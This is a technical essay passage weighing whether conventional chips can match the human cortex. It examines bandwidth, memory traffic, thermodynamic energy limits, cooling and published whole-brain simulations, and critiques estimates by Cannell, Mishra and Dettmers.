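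Shainline notes that an electronic circuit can drive only about ten others directly, because each extra wire adds resistance and stores charge, which slows the signal. A cortical neuron drives thousands, so engineers give each artificial neuron an address and send its spikes over shared lines, relying on the speed of electronics to carry all the messages in time.

Whether this works depends on how busy the lines are. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, where messages arrive at random, the average wait on a line that is busy half the time is about as long as it takes to send a message. The wait is nine times that long when the line is busy 90 per cent of the time, and 99 times at 99 per cent. Long queues can form even on short lines, so this is a problem of bandwidth more than distance. Engineers can solve it by adding lines, if they have room.

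Doubling the width of a flat chip gives it four times as many circuits but only twice as much edge for connections. The usual measure of this limit is bisection bandwidth, the amount of data per second that can pass between two equal halves of a machine, divided where the connection between them is narrowest. For a machine with *N* parts, it grows as *N*^(1/2) if the machine is flat, because the halves meet along a line, and as *N*^(2/3) if it is solid, because they meet across a surface. The brain has the advantage of a solid machine because its long axons run through the space beneath the folded cortex.

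The brain needs relatively little bandwidth between its two halves. The hemispheres communicate mainly through the corpus callosum, a bundle of roughly 200 million axons. If each axon carries one spike per second and a computer uses 8 bytes per spike, the traffic comes to 1.6 gigabytes per second. Even at 100 spikes per second in every axon, it would be 160 gigabytes per second, while a single A100 GPU can exchange 600 gigabytes per second with neighbouring GPUs. One spike may act on many synapses on the far side, but a machine can send one message across and copy it there.

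A machine would get this benefit only if engineers placed closely connected neurons near each other, as they are in the brain. Végh and Berki similarly recommend direct wires between neighbouring processors, with a separate set of shared lines for messages between clusters. This proposal makes their case less discouraging than it first appears, because it addresses the queues without making the machine smaller.

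Links between chips have also improved quickly. *The pace of progress 4 years later*, a retrospective on a 2021 essay that used the same moon comparison, reports that their bandwidth has met or exceeded the essay's ambitious targets. The density of the fast memory on chips has improved much less. Tesla's D1, the essay's main example of a chip for very large machines, failed. If density continues to stall, companies will have to rely more on connecting chips for growth, and the traffic between chips will matter more.

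### The traffic of a simulated cortex

If a machine copied all 16 billion neurons of the cortex in real time, and each neuron fired once per second, the machine would have to transmit roughly 16 billion spikes per second.

Eight bytes are enough for a message with the sender's address and the time of the spike. All the messages together come to about 0.13 terabytes per second, counting each spike once, before the machine copies it to the places where it has an effect. The machine must also look up the strength of each synapse that a spike reaches. With 10^14 synapses and one byte per strength, it reads 100 terabytes per second. Delivering the effects of spikes therefore takes nearly 800 times as much bandwidth as sending the messages, but most of that traffic can stay inside the accelerators.

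Storing the synapse strengths takes 100 terabytes, or 1,250 accelerators with 80 gigabytes each. The machine must also store the address of the neuron each synapse acts on, which takes about 3 bytes per synapse if each accelerator handles a few million neurons. That raises the totals to 400 terabytes of storage, 5,000 accelerators and 400 terabytes read per second.

An H100, the accelerator that followed the A100, can read 3.35 terabytes per second from its memory. Five thousand of them can read almost 17,000 terabytes per second, about 42 times what the simulation needs. The machine would need thousands of accelerators to hold the synapses, and that many would in theory provide plenty of memory bandwidth.

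In practice the machine would get much less than its peak memory bandwidth, because memory chips are fastest when they deliver long blocks of neighbouring data, and a simulated spike needs small pieces from many places. *The Dimensionality Gap* (Mishra, 2026) estimates that GPUs reach only 1 to 10 per cent of their peak bandwidth on such work. At 10 per cent, the 5,000 accelerators could still read four times as much data as they need, but at 1 per cent they could read less than half of it. Programmers can raise the usable bandwidth by storing together all the synapses on one accelerator that respond to the same neuron. The running totals of the receiving neurons take up only about 13 megabytes per accelerator, so they fit in the fast memory on the chip.

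The firing rate matters as much as the hardware. At 9.6 spikes per second, the highest of the estimates based on the brain's energy use, all traffic would be almost ten times as heavy as at one spike per second. Even at one spike per second, a program that updated every synapse each millisecond would need a thousand times as much memory bandwidth as one that updated a synapse only when a spike arrived.

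Bandwidth between accelerators is less of a problem. Even if every spike went to every accelerator, each would receive 0.13 terabytes per second, about a fifth of what an A100's fastest links carry. Links across a whole site are usually much slower, so keeping most messages local would still help.

A synapse in the cortex adds a delay of at least half a millisecond, so the machine can collect all the spikes from half a millisecond of simulated time and send them together. To keep up with real time, it has to finish each exchange within half a millisecond. Crossing a kilometre of fibre takes only 1 per cent of that time, which leaves the rest for switches, queues and computing. Connections between distant areas of the brain have longer delays, so the machine has even more time to deliver the messages that travel furthest.

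The slow axons that limit the brain therefore make it easier to simulate. Running the same simulation a hundred times faster would cut the time available for a message from half a millisecond to 5 microseconds, and a message crossing the site would need all of that time to travel through the fibre. Shainline's trade-off therefore applies to machines that are much faster than people.

Experience with simulations supports the concern about moving data. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* cites a 2020 analysis that found that memory bandwidth and link latency were the main bottlenecks, especially in networks of many neurons with many inputs each. Both have improved more slowly than arithmetic speed over the past two decades. Even so, *CerebroSim* (2026) already presents a whole-brain simulator with 100 trillion synapses on a supercomputer.

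### Mishra's three barriers

Mishra used similar quantities but was much more pessimistic, concluding that it is infeasible to copy a brain on conventional chips because flat chips can't carry the traffic, their memory can't keep up with the synapses, and they use too much energy. All three calculations have serious problems.

The first barrier concerns bisection bandwidth. For a brain with 86 billion neurons, the advantage of a solid machine over a flat one is *N*^(2/3) divided by *N*^(1/2), or *N*^(1/6), which is about 66, not the 660 or so that Mishra gives. Mishra multiplies 660 by 7,000, the number of connections per neuron, and gets an overhead of 4.6 million data movements. The corrected product is about 460,000, and most of it is not due to flatness, since a solid machine would have to serve the same 7,000 connections.

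Even the factor of 66 applies only to a single flat chip that holds the entire brain. A real machine has thousands of chips in racks, with cables between them in every direction, so it is flat only within each chip. The calculation also assumes that the brain uses all the bisection bandwidth that three dimensions allow, but the light traffic through the corpus callosum suggests that the brain uses much less.

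For the second barrier, Mishra multiplies 86 billion neurons by one spike per second, 7,000 connections and 8 bytes, which gives 4.8 petabytes per second, or 1,400 times the memory bandwidth of an H100 GPU. At a tenth of that firing rate, the gap would be 140-fold, and Mishra estimates that closing even that would take 20 to 30 years. This estimate is for a single GPU to gain enough bandwidth to simulate a whole brain, but 1,400 GPUs together have the full bandwidth today. Storing one byte for each of Mishra's 6 × 10^14 connections would take 7,500 GPUs, so a machine with enough memory would already have more than enough peak bandwidth.

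The third barrier depends on an estimate that an H100 uses 60 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) for each pair of one multiplication and one addition. The chip draws 700 watts and has a peak rate of about 10^15 FLOP/s for 16-bit numbers. Each pair counts as two operations, so the chip uses about 1.4 picojoules per pair at that rate, about 40 times less than the estimate. Moving data takes a lot of additional energy, so the actual energy use is higher than 1.4 picojoules. Mishra's abstract gives a total of 6 megawatts, but the calculation in the paper produces only 6 kilowatts, or 60 kilowatts with a tenfold allowance for memory.

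Some of the argument still holds after these corrections. GPUs are poorly suited to copying a brain because they read scattered data inefficiently and have to keep moving synaptic strengths, which the brain uses where they are stored. Mishra acknowledges that the three barriers don't prove impossibility and that a cluster of 10^4 to 10^6 GPUs could overcome them. The low end of that range is fairly close to the 5,000 accelerators needed to store a simulated cortex. Ten thousand H100s would draw 7 megawatts, so the abstract's figure of 6 megawatts may be about right, though the paper doesn't derive it.

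Mishra calls a machine of that size impractical, but AI companies already operate clusters with more than 10,000 GPUs. Mishra's claim is also narrower than Dettmers's because it concerns copying the brain, and Mishra allows that language models may not need brain-like hardware. To copy the brain, Mishra recommends stacking chips in layers and connecting them with light, much as Shainline does.

### What a slower machine could still do

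Even if the pessimists are right about queues and memory, and a machine with the cortex's abilities runs at a hundredth of the cortex's speed, it could still do the same computation. A computer with enough memory that follows the same steps gets the same answer however long each step takes.

Végh and Berki doubt that this holds for simulated brains, where the relative timing of signals matters, because messages in a computer network arrive at unpredictable times. But a program can wait at the end of each simulated step until every message has arrived. They object that this makes the simulation much slower. It does, but all the simulated neurons slow down together, so the order of events inside the simulation stays correct.

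If a person needs a third of a second to recognise a face, the machine would need half a minute. It could not catch a ball, drive in traffic or hold a normal conversation, because the world around it would not slow down too. It could prove a theorem, but a proof that takes a person a day would take it more than three months, and a ten-year project would take a thousand years. Running many slow machines at once would help only with work that they could divide. Such slowness would make the machine useless for many purposes, but it wouldn't make it unintelligent. Dettmers's definition of AGI as something that responds to problems as a competent human would includes no time limit.

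Tasks with deadlines require few sequential steps. The computer scientists Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard pointed out in 1982 that neurons take a few milliseconds to respond, while people can recognise a picture or understand a word in a few hundred milliseconds. The brain must therefore do these things in about 100 sequential steps. This is possible only because it does a huge amount of work in parallel at each step, so a machine that copied its method would need a lot of bandwidth.

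A much larger machine could be spread over a site a kilometre wide and lose little time to signal delays. If a task allows half a second for 100 steps, each step can take 5 milliseconds, a thousand times as long as a signal takes to cross a kilometre of fibre. A hundred crossings would add half a millisecond. Longer tasks can involve more crossings, but they also allow more time. At 5 milliseconds per step, a week of uninterrupted thought has room for about 120 million steps in a row, and if each ended with a signal crossing the site, the fibre would add about ten minutes.

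## Whether energy and heat rule out a machine as capable as the cortex

Engineers can build a larger machine to hold more parts, but every part gives off heat. Dettmers argued that silicon packed as tightly as the brain would overheat, while the brain needs only 20 watts. Physics sets a minimum energy for some steps of a computation, so one way to test the argument is to compare the energy that brains and chips use with that minimum.

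### The least heat a computation can release

Imagine a box that holds a single gas molecule and has a removable wall down the middle. A molecule on the left stands for 0 and one on the right stands for 1. Erasing the bit means making sure the molecule is on the left, wherever it started. A machine could remove the wall and slowly push a piston in from the right until only the left half of the box remains. The molecule pushes back with an average pressure of *kT*/*V*, where *T* is the absolute temperature, *V* is the volume open to the molecule and *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin. Adding up the work as the volume falls by half gives

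*W* = ∫ (*kT*/*V*) d*V* = *kT* ln 2

The molecule's temperature is unchanged, and so is its energy, so all the work ends up as heat in the surroundings. The physicist Rolf Landauer argued in 1961 that every method of erasing a bit produces at least this much heat. Erasing a bit leaves it with one possible state instead of two, which lowers its entropy by *k* ln 2. The second law of thermodynamics requires the surroundings to gain at least that much entropy, which at temperature *T* takes at least *kT* ln 2 of heat. This minimum, called the Landauer limit, is 3.0 × 10^-21 joules at body temperature (310 kelvin).

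The limit applies only to steps that destroy information. In 1973, Charles Bennett began studying algorithms that need less energy because more of their steps can be reversed, according to *Beyond Number of Bit Erasures*. Nobody has yet made this "reversible computing" practical. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), Wolpert reports that most statistical physicists now regard it as a non-starter.

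Ordinary circuits use much more energy than the Landauer limit because their bits have to survive thermal noise. If the right state of a bit is lower in energy than the wrong one by *E*, noise puts the bit in the wrong state with a probability of about e^(−*E*/*kT*). At room temperature, a gap of 0.1 electronvolts (1 electronvolt, or eV, is 1.6 × 10^-19 joules) allows errors about 2 per cent of the time. A gap of 1 eV lowers the rate to about 10^-17, but a chip with five billion transistors switching a billion times per second would still make dozens of errors a second. At 1.5 eV it would make about one a month. An ordinary circuit turns all of this energy into heat each time it changes the bit, so it uses at least 50 times the Landauer limit.

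In principle, a more careful circuit could avoid that waste by recovering most of the energy that held the bit in place. It would lose only about *kT* ln 2, however reliable the bit was. Mike Frank, a leading researcher on reversible computing, agreed with this in a comment on *Time and energy costs to erase a bit*, but added that such methods generally take longer and that most analyses ignore the energy needed to run the controls. Speed matters because, in the example of the molecule in the box, a fast piston heats the molecule as it pushes, which increases the work. *Refining Landauer's Stack* (Boyd, Riechers and Crutchfield, 2020) found that when the controls follow the same sequence forwards and backwards in time, the energy needed for erasure is far above Landauer's minimum and grows without limit as the error rate approaches zero. The paper recommends developing controls without that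 symmetry.

### Cannell's case that the brain is near its limits

In *Brain Efficiency*, Jacob Cannell, an engineer who works on AI, used these ideas to argue that the brain is about as efficient as a conventional computer of its size can be. He disagrees with Dettmers's conclusion and expects machines to match people, but he wanted to show that they would then have little room to improve their hardware quickly.

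Cannell's argument starts with the wires. He treats a wire as a chain of tiles about a nanometre long, each of which uses the energy of one reliable bit as the signal passes. At 1 eV per tile, that is roughly 10^-19 joules per bit per nanometre, or 100 femtojoules (10^-13 joules) per millimetre. He finds that real chips use about this much. Assuming that each of the brain's fibres carries 10 bits per second on average, he calculates that the brain's wiring needs at least 1 watt, or 0.1 watts with less reliable signals.

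The 1-watt figure implies about a million kilometres of fibre. This is reasonable, since the cortex alone has about two million kilometres of axon, at four kilometres per cubic millimetre. But the data rate looks high, because neurons in the cortex fire about once per second or less, so each spike would have to carry 10 bits or more.

Cannell assumes that a synapse multiplies its input by its strength with 8-bit precision, which means distinguishing 256 levels. The synapse does this with a current of many charged particles, and the random variation in a current of *N* particles is about 1/√*N* of the total. Keeping the variation below one part in 256 requires at least 256², or about 65,000, particles, which Cannell rounds to 100,000. At about 0.1 eV per particle, one operation uses around 10^-15 joules, so 10^14 to 10^15 operations per second need 0.1 to 1 watt.

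Together, the wires and synapses need up to 2 watts, and Cannell puts the brain's actual power use at 10 watts. He concludes that the brain is within about a factor of ten of the limit for its size. The limit depends on size because a smaller brain would have shorter wires, which would use less energy.

The synapse estimate depends heavily on the figure of 8 bits of precision. By the same rule, the 26 levels that Bartol and colleagues found need only about 700 particles, which cuts the energy nearly a hundredfold. Cannell accepts that most synapses are less precise, but he thinks that the few precise ones account for most of the total and that learning requires 5 to 8 bits.

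### Fetching data takes more energy than using it

Cannell's figures help to explain why current chips are poor at imitating brains. A GPU keeps a network's strengths in memory chips about 3 centimetres from the circuits that use them. To simulate a brain with 10^15 bits of synaptic strengths, it has to bring all of them across that distance at every step:

10^15 bits × 10^-19 joules per bit per nanometre × 3 × 10^7 nanometres = 3,000 joules

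Moving the synaptic strengths from memory to the GPU 100 times per second takes 300 kilowatts, not counting the arithmetic. The brain avoids most of this energy use because each synapse stores its strength where it is used. Only the outputs of neurons travel far, and there are about 10,000 times fewer of them than there are synapses.

Real memory chips use even more energy than this. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) gives about 5 picojoules for reading one bit from memory, which would raise the 300 kilowatts to 500. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that adding two 32-bit numbers takes 20 femtojoules, while fetching them from memory takes 1.3 nanojoules, about 65,000 times as much. At 1.3 nanojoules per fetch, the simulated brain would need 2 megawatts for fetching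 alone.

Two changes to the program greatly reduce the power needed. The first is to read a synapse's strength only when a spike arrives, which at one spike per second cuts Cannell's figure from 300 kilowatts to 3 kilowatts.

The other way to save energy is to run many copies of the brain at once. A chip that has fetched a block of connection strengths can apply them to the current signals of a thousand copies before it fetches the next block. It then fetches each strength once per step instead of a thousand times, and the copies share the 300 kilowatts, which is 300 watts each. The same saving occurs when a chip multiplies two *n*-by-*n* tables of numbers. It fetches only 2*n*² numbers but does *n*³ multiplications, so it uses each number *n* times.

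In the comments on *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell estimated that a machine running about 1,000 copies of a brain-sized network would use about a megawatt, or 1 kilowatt per copy. A 2021 GPU did about as much arithmetic as he attributes to a brain but had less than a thousandth of the memory. The machine would therefore need about 1,000 GPUs to hold one network, and those GPUs could run about 1,000 copies of it. Power per copy stays this low only while the copies share the same connection strengths. If they learned different things, the machine would have to store and fetch each copy's changes separately.

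Neurons may have their own way to send less data. Wu and colleagues took a standard image-recognition network and replaced its simple units with branched ones, in which each branch processed its own inputs before the unit combined the results. With total computation held constant, the branched networks were about as accurate as the original with as few as a quarter of the units. Branching reduced the number of outputs sent from one layer to the next without making the networks more capable. Much of the value of the branches that Dettmers counts as extra computation could therefore lie in saving energy on communication.

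### Large memory or fast clock

The cost of moving data is also the basis of Cannell's explanation for why brains are slow. If a machine uses all of its memory at every step, its power is roughly

*P* = *e* × *M* × *f*

where *M* is the number of bits in memory, *f* is the number of steps per second and *e* is the energy needed to use one bit. With *P* and *e* fixed, doubling the speed means halving the memory. Cannell calculates that a brain-like machine that used 10 watts at a thousand steps per second would use 10 kilowatts at a million and 10 megawatts at a billion.

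Cannell thinks a large, slow memory is better for anything that has to learn. A person takes in about a million bits per second for about a billion seconds, or 10^15 bits, and 2 × 10^14 synapses with 5 bits each also hold 10^15 bits. Cannell doubts that this is a coincidence, but it probably is, because people forget nearly everything they see, and a person of 60 doesn't have twice as many synapses as one of 30.

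The trade-off is sound, but it limits speed only at a given power. Adding GPUs would speed up a single copy of a brain to some extent, though Cannell writes that it would not help, and that 1,000 GPUs could run 1,000 copies at normal speed but not one copy a thousand times faster. If engineers spread the same network over ten times as many chips, each chip would have a tenth as much to read and could read it ten times as often. The machine would be faster, but it would use ten times the power and have more traffic between its chips.

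### Objections to Cannell's limits

Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who had given a talk supporting Cannell's view, offered a prize for checking it. *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* and several later posts drew more than 100 technical comments.

DaemonicSigil argues in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* that none of Cannell's energy requirements follow from thermodynamics. The energy needed to erase a bit reliably can approach *kT* ln 2. Moving a bit has no minimum energy, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers digitally erases at most 16 bits, which takes 0.32 eV, while Cannell's analog method takes about 6,000 eV.

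Cannell replied that he had meant conventional computers, which lose the full energy of every bit, and that the 0.32 eV figure leaves out many switches and wires that a working multiplier contains. Ho and colleagues estimate that a very efficient 4-bit multiplier has 300 transistors, of which about 10 per cent switch in each operation. An 8-bit multiplier needs about four times as many, so about 120 would switch. If each used 1 eV, plus 10 eV for its attached wires, the total would be roughly 1,300 eV, which is between the two earlier figures.

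In *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses*, Byrnes disputed the model in which a wire passes a bit from tile to tile. When a circuit changes the voltage at one end of a short wire, the voltage changes along the whole wire almost at once. Energy is lost because the wire stores charge, and the loss rises with the square of the voltage. Transistors need about 500 millivolts to switch reliably, so chips use that voltage on the wires as well. The wire alone could carry a clear signal at about 0.7 millivolts, which would reduce the loss by a factor of about 500,000.

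This explains why Cannell's figure matches real chips even if his reason is wrong. According to Ho and colleagues, a typical wire on a chip has a capacitance (the charge it stores per volt) of 2 × 10^-13 farads per millimetre. Charging and discharging a millimetre of wire at 0.7 volts therefore uses about 100 femtojoules. Reducing this loss would require either tiny voltage converters at every transistor or a new kind of switch that works at about a millivolt. Byrnes thinks both are physically possible, but he doesn't expect either in commercial chips soon.

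Another participant, spxtr, tested the tile model on a real cable. According to *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*, a 100-metre coaxial cable with 1 watt of signal power loses 0.906 watts as heat and could in theory carry 160 billion bits per second. That is about 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, less than a hundredth of the 10 femtojoules that Cannell gave for the most energy-efficient wires. The example shows that Cannell's figure is not a law of physics, but it may still be a practical limit for chips, because a coaxial cable is far too thick to use inside one. Gietelink Oldenziel, who judged the entries as a layman on whether they added new technical arguments, gave prizes to DaemonicSigil, Byrnes, spxtr and Ege Erdil, and wrote that he had become much more sceptical of Cannell's model.

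### From 1.26 to ten billion times the Landauer limit

The AI-safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky raised a simpler objection in the prize thread. To transmit one signal, a synapse releases about 10,000 molecules and then has to collect them again, and thousands of ions flow through the cell's membrane and have to be pumped back. He couldn't see how such a process could be even within a factor of a thousand of the limit, and he had earlier estimated that the brain uses half a million times the minimum energy.

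Cannell answered in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* that 10 watts divided among 10^14 synaptic operations per second is about 600,000 eV per operation. Cutting that by a factor of a million would leave less than 1 eV, which is not enough for one reliable bit in a conventional circuit, and he thinks a synapse does much more than handle one bit. He and Yudkowsky disagree mainly about how much computation a synaptic signal represents. If it is a single yes-or-no decision, the 10,000 molecules are extremely wasteful.

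The same question accounts for most of the spread among published estimates. The lowest is from Ma and Guo (2025), who conclude in *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* that the brain uses only 1.26 times the Landauer limit. They simulated small groups of neurons, estimated how many patterns of activity a whole brain could store, and converted this into at most 6.24 × 10^18 FLOP/s. They calculate that this much computation requires at least 2.37 watts, and they take the brain to use 3 watts for computing and communication. Their minimum works out to 128 erased bits per operation, the size of two 64-bit numbers, the most precise format in common use. No one has found evidence that neurons work with nearly that much precision.

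Other assumptions about the computation give very different results, even with the same 3 watts:

| Computation attributed to the brain | Least power | Actual use compared with the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 6.24 × 10^18 FLOP/s, 128 bits each (Ma and Guo) | 2.37 W | 1.26 times |
| 10^15 FLOP/s (Carlsmith), 128 bits each | 0.0004 W | about 8,000 times |
| 10^11 spikes per second, one bit each (Sandberg) | 3 × 10^-10 W | about 10^10 times |

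Levy and Calvert's ratio of 10^8 falls between the last two rows because they counted the information neurons handle, not the arithmetic needed to imitate them. Ma and Guo's ratio is close to 1 only because their estimate of the brain's computation is so high. They treat that closeness as evidence for their model of the brain, but the ratio can't confirm an estimate it depends on.

The physicist Jess Riedel thought it very unlikely that the brain is anywhere near the Landauer limit. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020), his example is living things that use billions of molecules to communicate about 5 bits. This view seems right. Cannell's factor of ten refers to a much higher limit, the one for circuits that dissipate the energy of every bit, and it may be roughly correct if synapses are as precise as he assumes.

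### How much more efficient chips can become

Conventional chips are further from their limits than Cannell estimates brains are from theirs. Ho and colleagues calculated the limit for chips by adding the energy that transistors use to the energy lost in the wires between them. They assumed that an ideal chip would switch between 30 and 3,000 transistors for each 4-bit operation, at 3 × 10^-20 to 10^-18 joules per switch. For the wires, they multiplied capacitance, length, number and the square of the voltage. They repeatedly drew random values from all these ranges, and the typical result was 4.7 × 10^15 4-bit operations per joule, with an uncertainty of about a factor of five either way.

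Operations on more precise numbers take more energy, so the estimate falls to 2.9 × 10^14 operations per joule for the 16-bit numbers common in AI. That is about 200 times the efficiency of the H100. Ho and colleagues estimate that efficiency could still improve by a factor of 50 to 1,000.

They also report that GPU efficiency has doubled about every 2.7 years. On that trend, the chips of late 2026 should be about three times as efficient as the H100, which went on sale in 2022, and would still need to improve about 70-fold to reach the estimated limit. Nvidia's B200, announced in 2024, roughly fits the trend. It does 2.25 × 10^15 16-bit FLOP/s on about 1,000 watts, or 1.6 times as many operations per joule as the H100. If the trend continues, chips will reach the limit in the early 2040s.

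These efficiencies show how much power a machine would need to match the brain's arithmetic:

| Brain's computation | H100 chips | Limit, 16-bit | Limit, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^15 FLOP/s | 700 W | 3.4 W | 0.2 W |
| 10^17 FLOP/s | 70 kW | 340 W | 21 W |
| 10^21 FLOP/s | 700 MW | 3.4 MW | 210 kW |

Conventional chips may be able to do the arithmetic on 20 watts if Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 is about right, but if Dettmers's 10^21 is right, 20 watts is too little by a factor of at least 10,000. The table leaves out memory, which at present would use more power than the arithmetic in the top row. Reading 10^15 bits per second at 5 picojoules each takes 5 kilowatts. To get near 20 watts, engineers would have to store the connection strengths next to the circuits that use them, as the brain does.

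### Stacked chips and liquid cooling

Memory and circuits are easiest to place that close together in a solid block, but a block is harder to cool than a flat chip. Cannell illustrated the problem with the formula for an object that loses heat only by radiation. By that formula, a brain giving off 10 watts from a surface of 0.01 square metres would settle at about 90°C. Shrinking it to a tenth of its width at the same power would raise it to about 1,180 kelvin, and a full-sized brain running at a billion steps per second would be hotter than the surface of the sun.

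Participants in the prize thread pointed out that brains and chips don't cool themselves this way, since blood carries heat out of the brain and air or water carries it away from a chip. The heat removed depends on the area of contact, the temperature difference and how fast the fluid flows. Cannell replied that he had only meant to show how hot the parts would get without such cooling, and that little else in his argument depended on that point.

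A commenter on *Brain Efficiency* estimated that water flowing at 100 metres per second through pipes with a total cross-section of 0.01 square metres could remove 400 megawatts of heat as it warmed from 0 to 100°C. The arithmetic is correct, and 400 megawatts is 40 times what Cannell's fastest brain would produce. But forcing water that quickly through a chip's fine channels would take enormous pressure, so the estimate is a limit on how much heat the water could absorb rather than a workable design.

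A stack of chips overheats much sooner. Cannell puts the heat output of a 2021 GPU at close to a million watts per square metre. Suppose engineers stacked layers of such circuits, each a tenth of a millimetre thick, and cooled only the top. Heat from each layer would have to pass through all the layers above it, so the temperature difference between bottom and top would rise with the square of the number of layers. In solid silicon it would be about 33 degrees for 10 layers and 3,300 degrees for 100, and the materials that join real layers conduct heat less well. According to Cannell, this heat buildup is why fast processors are flat.

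Running liquid through channels between the layers removes heat without sending it all the way to the top, though the channels take up space that could have held circuits. Slowing the circuits down also reduces heat, and a machine that copied the brain's methods could be slow. A block the size of the cortex that used 1 kilowatt, 50 times the power of a whole brain, would need only about 0.7 litres of water per minute if the water warmed by 20 degrees. Using a colder liquid to keep the circuits at a tenth of room temperature would make the Landauer limit ten times lower, but even a perfect refrigerator would use nine joules to remove each joule of heat, which cancels the gain.

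Dettmers's claim about overheating therefore depends on his estimate of the brain's computation. Half a litre of silicon performing 10^21 FLOP/s would give off 700 megawatts at the H100's efficiency, and nobody could cool it. Even at the efficiency limit Ho and colleagues calculated, it would give off 3.4 megawatts. But at 10^15 FLOP/s, the computation would take about as much power as a single H100, which air or water can cool easily.

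### Matching the brain with more than 20 watts

A machine doesn't have to fit into half a litre or run on 20 watts. Signals cross a site a kilometre wide in microseconds, so engineers can spread the heat over thousands of separately cooled chips. The total power affects the machine's running cost but doesn't determine whether it can work.

One participant in the prize thread calculated that a machine with the abilities of a person and 1,000 times the power use of a brain would draw about 20 kilowatts. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, its electricity would cost $2 an hour, less than the minimum wage in many countries. Cannell largely agreed, but noted that the world produces less than 5 terawatts of electricity, enough for at most 250 million such machines. Energy would therefore limit how many of these machines people could run, but it would not rule out building one.

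Brains are under much stronger pressure to save energy than machines are. *Energy-efficient information transfer at thalamocortical synapses* describes an earlier experiment on the synapse that relays signals from the eye to the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain. Larger currents would have transmitted more information, but the natural size transmitted the most information per unit of energy. An animal that has to find its own food may gain from that compromise, while a machine connected to a power station can use more energy to transmit more information. A commenter on *Brain Efficiency* argued that birds fly further per calorie than aeroplanes, but fuel is so cheap that the aeroplane's higher consumption hardly matters to someone crossing the Atlantic.

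Energy efficiency does matter for a machine that carries its own power supply, and Cannell expects inefficient hardware to hold back robots. A battery-powered robot can't spare 20 kilowatts for computing. A remote computer could do most of the work, but the robot would still need enough computing power on board to keep its balance if the connection failed.

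## Cortex-sized networks that have been simulated or built

Supercomputers can now run networks with as many neurons as a human brain, so researchers can test whether a network of that size works and how fast it runs. They describe a simulation's speed by its real-time factor, which is the computing time divided by the brain time simulated. A simulation with a factor of 100 takes 100 seconds to cover one second of brain activity.

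Most of these simulations use a simple model neuron called leaky integrate-and-fire. It keeps a running total of its inputs, which slowly leaks away, and fires a spike and resets whenever the total crosses a threshold.

### Simulations of whole brains

In 2013, Japanese and German researchers used 82,944 processors of the K computer in Kobe to simulate 1.73 billion neurons and 10.4 trillion synapses. Simulating one second of activity took 40 minutes, which is 2,400 times slower than real time. The computer drew more than 12 megawatts.

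Software accounted for a lot of that slowness. On JUQUEEN, a supercomputer in Jülich, a network of 0.52 billion neurons and 5.8 trillion synapses needed 28.5 minutes per second of activity. The programmers calculated that a better algorithm would cut this to 5.2 minutes on the same machine. They were more worried about memory. According to TOP500's *Software Breakthrough Paves the Way for Full Brain Simulations on Exascale Supercomputers*, their older software would have needed more memory for a whole brain than even the planned exascale machines had. (An exascale machine performs at least 10^18 operations per second.)

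Lu, Du and colleagues (2022), in *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain*, simulated a network with 86 billion neurons, the full number in a human brain, and 47.8 trillion synapses. They scanned the brain of one team member, divided it into about 24,000 blocks and gave each block neurons in proportion to its grey matter. They used scans of the white matter to set how likely any two blocks were to be connected. The simulation ran on 14,012 GPUs with 16 gigabytes of memory each.

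Simulating one second of activity took 65 seconds when the neurons fired 7 times per second on average, and 119 seconds when they fired 30 times. The firing rate more than quadrupled but the time less than doubled, so most of the computing time at the lower rate must have had little to do with spikes. A straight line through these figures suggests that the simulation would still need about 50 seconds at one spike per second, which is closer to the cortex's real rate.

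In Lu and colleagues' model, cortical neurons have about 1,000 synapses each, roughly a sixth of the real number, because the GPUs could not read memory or exchange data fast enough for more. The model also omits axonal delays, and its synapses don't learn. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023), another paper on the same model, also identifies memory and communication rather than arithmetic as the bottleneck.

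A 2025 run on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku simulated far fewer neurons in far more detail. It covered the whole cortex of a mouse, with 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses, and used a biophysical model of each neuron, which tracks electrical currents through the cell. *Fugaku Supercomputer Powers Detailed Mouse Brain Simulation* reports that the network covered 86 regions and used the Allen Institute's data on mouse cells and their connections. The run used 145,728 of Fugaku's nodes, which are separate computers, with about 62 neurons on each. Simulating one second of activity took about 32 seconds, and Fugaku draws about 30 megawatts.

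The largest run so far is from September 2026. Guangnan Feng and colleagues at Sun Yat-sen University used *CerebroSim* to simulate 86 billion simple neurons with 100 trillion synapses, this time with signal delays. They used 18,432 nodes of LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen, with almost 5 million neurons per node. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) puts the whole machine's power draw at 42.2 megawatts. The nodes used in the simulation would draw about 34 megawatts of that if they were loaded as heavily as in TOP500's benchmark. The core of the simulation ran for about 50 minutes, but the team did not publish how much brain time that covered, so its real-time factor is unknown.

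*Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues, 2025) estimates that JUPITER, a German supercomputer and the fastest in Europe, could hold a network the size of the human cortex, with 20 billion neurons and 10^14 synapses. The team's largest actual run had 230 million neurons and 2.59 trillion synapses, on 1,024 GPUs of another machine. To estimate the memory needed for larger networks, they had four GPUs each build their share of one, as if thousands of others were building the rest, without running it. The estimate is careful and probably right, but it doesn't show how fast the network would run. Futurism's *Computer Brain* caused some confusion by reporting that the team had shown that such a network could run on JUPITER.

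| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Hardware | Real-time factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K computer, 2013 | 1.73 billion | 10.4 trillion | 82,944 processors | 2,400 |
| Lu and colleagues | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 14,012 GPUs | 65 to 119 |
| Mouse cortex on Fugaku, 2025 | 9 million, detailed | 26 billion | 145,728 nodes | about 32 |
| Golosio and colleagues, part of macaque cortex | 4.1 million | 24 billion | 32 GPUs | about 15 |
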